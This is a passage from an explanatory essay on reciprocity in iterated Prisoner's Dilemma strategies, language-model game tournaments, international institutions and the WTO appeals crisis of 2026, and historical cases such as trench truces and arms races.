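Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after getting T or R and changes it after getting P or S. In the example, A thinks it got S in round 3 and switches to defection. In round 4 A gets T and B gets S, so A keeps defecting and B starts to. Both then get P and switch, so they are cooperating again by round 6 without relying on luck. The strategy does badly against steady defectors, though, and with these payoffs it does not deter them. It tries cooperation every second round, so a defector alternately gets 5 points and 1 point. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so defecting is slightly better at any δ below 1.

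Errors hurt tit-for-tat in the reconstructed tournament too. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They add that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors.

### Extortion

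Tit-for-tat leaves both sides with nearly equal scores. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can enforce an unequal division instead. They proved, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) recounts, that a strategy that takes account only of the last round can impose a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. In an extortion strategy, the relation is

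A's average − P = χ × (B's average − P),

where A chooses χ, a number greater than 1. Whatever B gains above the payoff for mutual defection, A gains χ times as much.

With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, A can do this by using the probabilities in the second column below. The third column compares A's chance of cooperating in the next round with A's last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

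| Last round | A's chance of cooperating next | Change in A's cooperation | A's gain over P, minus three times B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change in the third column is 1/26 of the number beside it in the last column. Over a long match, A's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. The numbers in the last column must therefore also average zero, which means that A's gain over P is three times B's, however B plays.

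B still controls how many points the two sides earn in total. If B always defects, A ends up always defecting too, and both get 1 point a round. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and A averages about 3.73 points a round while B averages 1.91. This is the best B can do against A's strategy, even though B earns less than A. Tit-for-tat is the special case in which χ = 1 and the two sides do equally well.

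Extortion works as long as B adjusts to A and A does not adjust to B, but between equals there is no obvious reason for B to be the one who adjusts. If B refuses and defects, B gives up 0.91 points a round and A gives up 2.73, so A has more reason to back down. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) study strategies that hold out in this way, which they call unbending, and argue that they can foster fairness and cooperation. Extortioners also do badly against each other. If A and B each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, both demands can be met only if neither gains anything.

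When Knight and colleagues added strategies of Press and Dyson's type to the field from the 1980 tournament, their rankings varied widely. A generous variant of these strategies came first. Ordinary generous tit-for-tat, which forgives about a third of defections, came third, one place above tit-for-tat.

People sometimes give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against either an extortionate program or a generous one. The extortionate program did better when the game was long and people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. A likely reason is that refusing to give in cannot change a fixed program's strategy, whereas it might change another government's policy. Resistance may also fail when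 the extortioner gains something extra by coming out ahead, as in the human experiment of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

### Language models as players

Axelrod's entrants had to write a complete rule in advance. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models choose each move during play. Before every move, they gave the model the standard payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. They told it to maximise its score and to give a reason before choosing.

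The main tournaments each began with 24 players: two copies of each of ten standard strategies, two of a Google model and two of an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, high scorers became more numerous and low scorers less so. The table gives the results for the more advanced pair of models.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Gemini copies at the end | GPT copies at the end |
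|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

These chances correspond to δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, of which only the last is below the threshold for cooperation. Gemini's behaviour followed the theory, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when cooperation was no longer advantageous. The difference in outcome looks larger than the difference in play because the rule for multiplying players was designed to magnify gaps in score. In the 75% tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

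Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played in one more tournament, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. It was the most forgiving of the three models, cooperating 63% of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

The models produced nearly 32,000 written reasons, and two other language models classified a tenth of them. For both Google's and OpenAI's models, about three-quarters of the reasons referred to the opponent's likely behaviour. About 95% of the reasons from Google's models mentioned how long the match might last, compared with about 76% from OpenAI's. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance that the match would end but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case it continued.

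Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning helped to produce the moves. The evidence fits that view but doesn't settle it. When the chance of ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 63% of moves where its reason mentioned the horizon and 82% of moves where it did not. In a 10% tournament to which the researchers kept adding a random player, it cooperated more often when its reason mentioned the horizon (93%) than when it did not (14%). Mentioning the future could help cause the move, or it could be more common in certain situations. The sample also contains only ten classified reasons from GPT-4o mini for the 75% tournament.

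Some later models from OpenAI and Google did not fit the 2025 description of OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across successive small OpenAI models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

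Affonso told the models that each game had ten rounds, and their cooperation rates differed most in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with the 10% to 20% usual among people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for such models, but acknowledges that they may just not be applying backward induction.

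Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, instead asked four models to write complete strategies, as Axelrod's entrants had done. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of instruction, and the three types then competed in simulated populations. When the types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies were the most likely to take over in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction. When each move also had a 10% chance of being flipped, that fell to 7. When moves could flip and aggressive players started as two-thirds of the population, aggressive strategies were the most likely to take over in all 12. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the strategies most prone to aggressive takeovers and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the most cooperative set, which is closer to the 2025 pattern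 than to Affonso's. But the models wrote aggressive strategies because they were asked to, so the results measure how well each type of strategy performs, not which type a model would choose.

Language models are also unreliable stand-ins for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with human data. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

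Moves in a game like this are weak evidence about what a model, or a government advised by one, would do in a real dispute. The researchers supplied the goal, the payoffs and a choice of two moves, and in a real dispute working those out is much of the difficulty. The models' training data also probably included a good deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Axelrod wrote in 2000 that the purpose of simulations of this kind is more to illuminate basic principles than to represent any particular case accurately. One simplification that matters especially for relations between states is that every player in all these tournaments had the same power to punish, and a defection left a cooperating opponent 3 points worse off no matter who that opponent was.

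## What institutions add to reciprocity

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments faced one opponent at a time, and both sides knew which move counted as cooperation. Governments bargain with dozens of others at once, often over terms that nobody has yet defined. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that these difficulties help explain why states build international regimes, which are sets of agreed principles, rules and procedures that govern one area of their dealings. One example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose rules became part of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995.

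### Why states want rules

Keohane started from an argument that the economist Ronald Coase made in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose soot from a paint factory lands on the washing of a nearby laundry. The laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law allows the soot, the laundry can pay the factory $15,000 to stop, and each comes out $5,000 ahead. If the law forbids it, the factory spends the $10,000 itself. Either way, the two sides reach the cheaper solution without an official telling them what it is.

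This works only if the law settles who is liable, both sides have full information and bargaining costs nothing. If surveys, lawyers and monitoring cost $12,000 and the deal would save the two sides only $10,000, they won't make it. Keohane inverted this argument to explain why governments want institutions. None of the three conditions holds between states, so governments will miss many deals that would benefit all of them. Institutions can help by bringing the conditions closer to being met. If a standard contract cut the cost of the soot deal to $4,000, the factory and the laundry would have $6,000 to share.

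Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the time and money spent finding, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement. A hundred states that negotiated tariffs pair by pair would need 4,950 sets of talks. A standing forum with common rules replaces most of them, and adding a new subject to it takes little extra work. The forum also lets governments trade concessions across subjects, so a country with nothing to offer on steel can offer something on farm goods.

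Governments also know more about their own plans than their partners do. Keohane drew on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer low prices, so owners of good cars decline to sell. Similarly, a government that cannot tell reliable partners from unreliable ones may turn down both. Laboratory subjects had much the same doubt about their partners when δ was only just high enough for cooperation. Regimes reduce this doubt by requiring governments to report what they do and bringing their officials together often enough to learn one another's intentions.

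Reciprocity can also fail when responsibility is unclear. If two governments have never agreed on what counts as a subsidy, each may sincerely believe that the other cheated first, and reciprocity then produces a feud like the one that follows a misread move in tit-for-tat. Oye argues that written standards of conduct make reciprocity more effective for this reason. Governments can use international rules to judge what to expect of one another and when a complaint is justified, though Keohane did not think these rules create liability as a court does.

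A regime still relies on retaliation, but makes it more likely to follow a real defection. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.6, a state gains from cheating on a partner that follows grim trigger only if the chance of detection is below two-thirds. A reporting system that raises that chance from 50% to 80% therefore removes the incentive to cheat without changing the punishment.

Keohane used the same reasoning to explain why regimes can survive the decline of the state that built them. Founding a regime takes a lot of resources, and a dominant state may be the only one that gains enough to provide most of them. Once the regime exists, those resources have already been spent, so its members need only consider whether the benefits justify the effort of running it. They may keep an imperfect set of rules that they would never have created from nothing.

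His own evidence for this was mixed. The oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. When the Iranian revolution cut supplies in 1979, they scrambled for oil anyway and bid up the price. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq in 1980, the agency helped persuade governments and companies to use their stocks instead of buying in panic, and prices rose less than in 1979. But stocks were also unusually high that year, so the agency was only partly responsible for the smaller rise.

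### Punishing the right party

In their conclusion to the 1985 symposium, Axelrod and Keohane describe the "sanctioning problem." Reciprocity among many parties fails if they cannot identify the defector, if they cannot retaliate against the defector alone, or if no one has enough reason to punish.

A state may have no reason to punish a cheater even when punishment would benefit the group. Suppose one of twenty states cheats, and any of the other nineteen could deter further cheating by giving up 2 points. Deterrence would save each of the nineteen 1 point, for a combined net gain of 17 points. But the state that acts would lose 1 point on balance, so each prefers to leave the punishment to another state.

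GATT's rules dealt with this by giving the injured state the right to retaliate. That state could ask the other members for permission to withdraw tariff concessions from the offender, in proportion to the loss it had suffered. The injured state had a motive to act, its complaint identified the offender, and states outside the dispute kept their concessions.

Charles Lipson's symposium paper, *Bankers' Dilemmas*, is about private lenders who faced a harder version of the problem. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not make the payments due on its foreign debt to more than 500 banks. As a group, the banks stood to lose least if they lent Mexico more, so that it could keep paying interest while it recovered. The plan required each bank to increase its loans by about 7%, so a bank that Mexico owed $10 million had to lend another $700,000. Each bank would have preferred to leave the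 new lending to the others, because their loans would protect the ones it had already made.

The largest banks had lent so much that a default could have ruined them, and they expected to deal with one another for many years. Small regional banks had less at stake and often wanted to leave foreign lending. They could also guess that the large banks would rescue Mexico even if the small ones didn't help.

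The solution was a hierarchy in which committees of large banks negotiated with the debtor for all the lenders, and the large banks took responsibility for getting the smaller ones to cooperate. If a small bank refused, they could exclude it from future joint loans or withdraw services it relied on. The International Monetary Fund helped by withholding its own loan until the banks had promised most of the $5 billion in new money. The hierarchy reduced a cooperation problem among hundreds of lenders to a smaller one among a few large banks, plus many separate relationships in which a large bank could punish a small one.

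The small banks had no comparable way to punish the large ones. The large banks cooperated because of their own exposure and their future dealings with one another. The example shows how a strong party can solve the sanctioning problem among weaker ones, but it does not show who would discipline the strong party.

### A judge without force

Lipson's large banks dealt with each other repeatedly, but Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked whether traders who never meet twice could still profit from being honest. Their example was the Champagne fairs in France, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Merchants there often traded on a promise of later delivery, and a cheat could be far away before his partner discovered the fraud. The merchants had judges and a body of commercial law, the law merchant,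 but the judges had little power over anyone who had gone home.

The model treats every trade as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a merchant can be honest or cheat. If news travels freely, merchants can stay honest even if the same two never meet again. A merchant who cheats one partner will be cheated by the next, and a merchant who fails to carry out this punishment will be cheated in turn. With the standard payoffs, merchants have no reason to cheat if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat between two parties that meet in every round. If no news travels, a merchant's conduct today has no effect on how later partners treat him, so everyone cheats.

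Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge. Each trade goes through five steps:

1. Each merchant can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who paid the fee and was cheated can complain, at a further cost.
4. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages against a cheat.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge cannot force him to pay and can only record that he did not.

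The merchants trade honestly if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they cheat, which in practice means refusing to do business.

Suppose the fee and a complaint each cost 1 point, and the victim receives only half of what the cheat hands over. The judge sets damages that take 2 points from the cheat and give the victim 1. An honest trade is worth 3 points, or 2 after the fee, while a merchant no one will trade honestly with gets 1. Good standing is therefore worth 1 extra point in every later round, or δ/(1 − δ) in total. At δ = 2/3 that is 2 points, and every merchant has just enough reason to do his part.

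| Decision | Worth doing if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pay damages after cheating | Good standing is worth at least what the damages cost | 2 against 2 |
| Trade honestly | Damages cost at least what cheating gains | 2 against 2 |
| Complain after being cheated | The victim receives at least the cost of complaining | 1 against 1 |
| Pay the fee before trading | An honest trade gains at least the fee | 2 against 1 |

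At δ = 0.8, good standing is worth 4 points, so any damages that cost the cheat between 2 and 4 points will work. At δ = 0.6, it is worth only 1.5 points, and no amount works, because damages large enough to deter cheating would be too large for a cheat to pay voluntarily. If checking a partner were free, δ would need to be only 0.5, the threshold for grim trigger. Merchants pay the fee because they don't know everyone's history. It is the only cost that arises while the system works, since the threat of complaints and damages is enough to deter cheating.

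The system can work under severe conditions if merchants trade often enough. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest trade, the fee is a third of the honest profit, and a complaint costs three times that profit. Merchants still do better by trading honestly when the discount factor δ is 0.9.

Merchants learn from the judge's record whom to punish, and they refuse to trade only with those who have unpaid judgments. They consult the record because a merchant who does not pay to do so cannot complain to the judge, and his partner will cheat him. They are willing to punish a merchant with a bad record because he would cheat them anyway, so they lose nothing by refusing to trade with him.

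A corrupt judge could threaten to record a false judgment against an honest merchant unless he paid a bribe. The threat fails if merchants expect that anyone who pays once will face further demands, because they then refuse to pay and stay away, and the judge loses a fee. With the figures above, deterring the judge this way requires a δ of at least 0.75 instead of 0.67. Milgrom and colleagues thought it harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real unpaid judgment, and they did not solve that case.

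Several other conditions have to hold. Moving wealth between merchants must not cost too much, or the damages a cheat would be willing to pay will leave the victim too little to make a complaint worthwhile. Everyone must consult the same record, and Milgrom and colleagues admit that the model does not explain how news of a fraud would travel between fairs. In the model, every merchant also has an endless supply of other partners. If one merchant handled a large share of the trade at the fair, the others would lose a good deal by shutting him out.

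Historians dispute whether the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating, so the fairs are poor evidence that a judge without force is enough. The mathematics does not depend on the fairs, but it shows only that such a system could work among states, which cannot jail one another.

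### Do institutions only mirror power?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power between states, thought that Keohane and his allies had misunderstood anarchy. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that they had underestimated how much it discourages cooperation. On his account, a state fears being cheated, but it also fears that a partner will gain more than it does from an honest agreement and later use the advantage against it. Better information about cheating does not remove the second fear.

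John Mearsheimer put the objection more strongly in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (winter 1994–95). He argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. The most powerful states create them to keep or increase their share of power, and obey the rules when it suits them. In his view, the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, not NATO, which was the form the American side of that balance took.

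Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that power and interests shape institutions, but argued that governments would not spend so much effort creating institutions and arguing over their rules if institutions had no effect. States design institutions because they expect them to change behaviour, so an institution can be a product of power and still have effects of its own. On unequal gains, they argued that states are more likely to settle on a division if an institution gives them reliable information about who is gaining what.

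Martin had already studied a case in which an institution seemed to matter. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain wanted its European Community partners to impose sanctions, which would cost some of them valuable trade. She found that the Community helped Britain win their support, because Britain could link the sanctions to a separate dispute over its payments to the Community's budget. That bargain would have been harder to make without a common forum.

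The effort governments put into institutions does not prove that institutions matter, because governments might also fight over an institution for prestige or because they wrongly believe it matters. A better test is what happens when the strongest member stops complying. Mearsheimer's view implies that the rules will immediately stop constraining that member, and that whatever survives will follow the interests of the next most powerful states. Keohane and Martin's view implies that the other members will try to keep the parts of the institution that save them trouble, and will accept rulings they dislike to keep them.

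The two views overlap in that neither Keohane nor Martin thought rules could compel a powerful state determined to ignore them. *After Hegemony* was also about a leading state that was growing weaker, not one that remained strong and turned against the rules.

### The WTO's appeals system in 2026

The WTO's system for settling disputes has much in common with the law merchant. A member that thinks another has broken the rules can ask for a panel of experts. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. Until December 2019, either side could first appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members whose decision was final. If the loser still does not comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate, but the value of that right depends on the winner's size.

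Every WTO member must consent to new appointments to the Appellate Body. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* describes how the United States has withheld its consent since 2017, after rulings that it says went beyond what members had agreed. These include rulings on US cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case, and the remaining seats have since become vacant.

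Members can still appeal, but no one can hear the appeal, so a panel report that is appealed never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. In the law merchant model, a cheat could similarly stop the judge from recording a judgment, and the other merchants would then have no agreed reason to refuse the cheat business.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, about four-fifths of the membership, asked for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the seats on its Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again. Its refusal alone was enough to block the request. The United States argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations to which members had never agreed, and had listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 at the previous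 month's meeting. Each side accuses the other of breaking the rules first.

The United States has itself appealed to the Appellate Body, whose seats it keeps empty. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported that in February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in a case brought by China. Other governments have done the same, including Indonesia, which appealed in 2022 after losing to the European Union over nickel exports. Any member can escape a ruling this way unless it has given up the option.

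Talks on repairing the system have achieved little. Members missed their own 2024 deadline. Ministers discussed reform for a day at their meeting in Yaoundé in March 2026 but reached no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Members' positions have moved closer only on making it easier for developing countries to bring disputes, and even there differences remain. A two-day WTO General Council meeting in October also ended without concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

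Mearsheimer would have expected this much, but what the other members did next fits Keohane and Martin better. On 30 April 2020, less than five months after the Appellate Body stopped working, 47 members notified the WTO of a replacement for use among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. Participants agree in advance to send appeals to arbitration, so they give up the option of blocking a ruling in a dispute with one another by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear each case.

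The WTO arbitration scheme gained its 62nd member, Cambodia, in September 2026 and now covers 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Its members include the European Union, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States, India or Indonesia.

A realist can object that the arrangement includes the world's largest traders apart from the United States, and so still reflects power. Its members may also be the governments that would have complied anyway. The cases decided so far only partly answer these objections. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, analyses the first appeal award under the arrangement, which concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia changed its procedures in November 2025 to remove elements found inconsistent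 with WTO rules, according to the WTO summary *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. But the European Union's economy is far larger than Colombia's, and the EU might have got its way without a ruling.

A dispute between the European Union and China over patent lawsuits is better evidence because the two are closer in strength. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the European Union. China could have kept the option of blocking such rulings, as the United States has, but it promised not to block them in exchange for the same promise from others.

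The rest of the system still works when the losing side chooses not to appeal. The meeting where Colombia reported its changes also authorised the European Union to retaliate against the United States over duties on Spanish olives. Where neither side has given up the option of a void appeal, a panel's report may serve mainly as a bargaining tool. In July 2026 a panel ruled for China against Türkiye's measures on electric vehicles, and the two governments have since asked the WTO to delay adopting the report until 17 December while they negotiate.

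Keohane's argument about transaction costs has also reappeared in the debate. In October 2026, the trade scholar Robert Wolfe told a Canadian parliamentary committee why he thought a stronger WTO was necessary. His case, as set out in Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026), is that uncertainty and costs will rise for everyone if the organisation fades away and trade breaks up into many small agreements. The prospect of higher costs gives the other members a reason to keep the rules, but the United States has less reason to return to them if it expects to get better terms from each partner separately.

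Brazil has asked for a WTO panel to examine additional American duties of 25% on most of its products and a further 12.5% imposed over alleged forced labour. The United States blocked the request at the November meeting, but WTO rules allow a member to block a panel only once. If the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases, and the ruling will never become binding. Brazil would then have to decide for itself whether to retaliate, without a final judgment to show other members which side had broken the rules.

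## Evidence from states of comparable strength

If reciprocity can sustain agreements anywhere, it should do so between opponents who can do each other about equal harm. If so, such opponents would reciprocate, and they would hold back because they expect retaliation. There is plenty of evidence that they reciprocate, though it is uneven. Their reasons for holding back are much harder to establish, because restraint looks the same whatever causes it.

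### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's most famous historical case is about soldiers rather than governments. In the First World War, many units on the Western Front reached unspoken truces with the enemy in the opposite trench. Some stopped shooting altogether, while others held their fire at mealtimes or spared certain places. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes shelling at set times, which let the other side predict it. Senior commanders constantly pressed their men to end the truces.

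Axelrod took his facts from a 1980 history by Tony Ashworth, who had used letters and archives and interviewed veterans. Axelrod treated each stretch of front as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He reasoned that each unit was always tempted to damage the enemy, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if a battle came, but that both units preferred mutual restraint to mutual fire. Since the same units faced each other for long periods, each could punish the other's breaches.

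Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) acknowledge in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* that many details fit this account. Units answered breaches with limited retaliation. They showed their skill by shooting up a harmless barn, and experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules. The truces collapsed after headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. A raid produced either prisoners or casualties, so a unit could not fake one, and each real raid provoked another. One soldier wrote a story in which the Germans save a truce by giving the British a fresh corpse to pass off as the result of a raid.

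Northcott and Alexandrova nevertheless think that the game explains little about the truces. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the breach, not equal to it as in tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players would never breach a truce, yet breaches were common, and soldiers had to find ways to restore calm afterwards. The local rules also became rituals and moral duties, which the game does not explain. Most importantly, Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. He attributed this largely to the type of unit, since truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units. The theory of repeated games allows for both truces and constant fighting, so it cannot explain on its own why one occurred rather than the other.

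The statistician Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology*, denies that soldiers on the Western Front were generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He argues that holding fire immediately reduced a soldier's own risk, so he needed no promise of later cooperation to do it. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) agreed with him. Gowa, in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), had already quoted Ashworth's remark that restricting aggression increased the chances of survival.

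If Gelman is right, the pressure to fight came from headquarters, and raids ended the truces because commanders could now check who was obeying. Axelrod's most striking evidence therefore fits both accounts, but the soldiers' retaliation fits his better. Infantrymen persuaded their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry whenever enemy guns fired, so that the opposing infantry would press its own gunners to stop. They evidently believed that the other side's restraint depended on what they did. The case is good evidence that people under fire use reciprocity, weaker evidence that the Prisoner's Dilemma describes their position, and little evidence about governments, which wanted the fighting to continue.

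### Arms races

Governments set their own military budgets, so arms races come closer to the theory's subject. In 1939 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a simple model of them:

change in A's arms = k × (B's arms) − a × (A's arms) + g.

Here k is the strength of A's reaction to B, a is the drag from the burden of A's existing arms, and g is A's standing hostility. B has a matching equation, with l for its reaction and b for its drag. The race levels off if a × b is greater than k × l, but if it is smaller, hostile states build faster and faster. Under some conditions, a cut by one side leads both to cut. But Crescenzi and colleagues report that the model has only limited empirical support.

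One reason may be that some rivals do not want a mutual halt. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways of slowing an arms race. They drew on races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war. The fullest earlier list of such races had eight, from France and England in 1840–66 to the United States and the Soviet Union.

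In some races, they argued, domestic pressure for military spending may be strong enough to make the game Deadlock, in which both sides prefer continuing to build over stopping together. Neither repetition nor reciprocity gives a government a reason to stop in that case. Negotiators may still succeed by adding another issue, so that the whole package is worth more to both sides than continuing to build.

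Downs and colleagues also show why a defensive step may fail to calm a rival. Suppose state A's new defences make each of state B's weapons 10% less effective. B then needs more weapons to achieve any given result, but because that result costs more, B may aim to achieve less. B will build fewer weapons than before if it is very sensitive to cost, and more if it is not.

The study's weakness is that preferences are hard to infer from conduct. Two governments that keep building arms might both prefer the race, or they might both want a halt but not trust each other, and their budgets would look the same either way. The study also leaves out races that ended in war, which makes it harder to learn when restraint fails completely.

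Two other papers from the same symposium in World Politics (1985) suggest that cooperation depends on more than repeated dealings. John Conybeare studied the trade wars of 1300–1700 between England and the Hanse, a league of mainly German trading towns. He regarded them as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that never developed into cooperation, and blamed transaction costs, the pursuit of special privileges and recession. Robert Jervis found that great powers tend to move from balancing against one another to working in concert after a large war against a state that sought dominance. The memory of such a war makes a breakdown in cooperation look more damaging, and cooperation is easier still if each power can see early that another is about to defect.

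### Measuring reciprocity in the Cold War

To look for reciprocity in everyday diplomacy, researchers list the reported acts of one government toward another, from threats to agreements, score each act on a scale from conflict to cooperation, and total the scores by week, month or year. They can then test whether the first government's conduct helps predict the second's, after allowing for the second's own past behaviour.

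Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used this method in their 1990 book *Three-Way Street*, on the United States, the Soviet Union and China. According to Crescenzi and colleagues' summary, the three states tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. The United States reciprocated more than the Soviet Union overall, but it became less consistent over time while the Soviet Union became more consistent. China and the Soviet Union also punished each other for cooperating with the United States. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that major hostility would not return to the international system, a forecast that now looks wrong.

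Rajmaira and Ward, writing in the same year about the same three states, found no such short-term reciprocity. They found that each state mostly continued its past behaviour. When a crisis pushed relations away from their usual level, the two sides reacted to each other until relations returned to it. Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the time periods used. Foreign ministries often take longer than a week to change policy, but an annual total hides most of what happened in a crisis as short as the one over Cuba.

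In later work on the United States and China, Goldstein found weak reciprocity and strong inertia, with each government returning less than it received. His model suggests that partial reciprocity works almost as well as full reciprocity when both sides care enough about the future. Deterring a government that expects to lose power soon would take a stronger response.

Reciprocity can sustain hostility as well as cooperation. In a 1993 study of military crises, Russell Leng found that states returned coercion more reliably than they returned cooperation. Goldstein and others found reciprocity between several pairs of Middle Eastern rivals between 1979 and 1995, but concluded that it was not enough to increase cooperation in the long term.

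In 1997, Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse applied the same methods to the war in Bosnia. They found some support for reciprocity between Serb forces and the international community. The international community also acted against Serb forces after attacks on the Bosnian side. The reciprocity is weak evidence against the idea that Serb forces were simply bullying, since a bully would have answered softness with aggression. However, Bosnia is an imperfect test of relations between equals because NATO was much stronger than the Serb forces.

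The scores in all these studies depend on how researchers weigh, for example, a border clash against a trade agreement, and they may omit secret diplomacy. Many of the models compare conditions and outcomes in the same period, so it is difficult to tell who responded to whom. Two governments may also change their behavior at the same time because both are reacting to something else.

### The laws of war

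War is a severe test of reciprocity, because the two sides have already stopped most other forms of cooperation and no court can restrain how they fight. The political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo collected data on how states treated their enemies in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. They used histories and press reports to judge how serious and frequent the violations were.

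Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, divides compliance into four levels. Of 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none. Enemies usually complied to a similar degree on a given subject. Their levels were the same in 54% of cases and differed by more than one step in only 7%.

Compliance varied most by subject. The table ranks eight subjects from best to worst, after adjusting for other differences between the cases.

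| Rank | Subject | Who can easily break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical and biological weapons | Only forces whose commanders issue the weapons |
| 2 | Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders |
| 3 | Conduct on the high seas | Ships' captains |
| 4 | Aerial bombing | Pilots |
| 5 | Cultural property | Individual soldiers |
| 6 | Treatment of the wounded | Individual soldiers |
| 7 | Prisoners of war | Individual soldiers |
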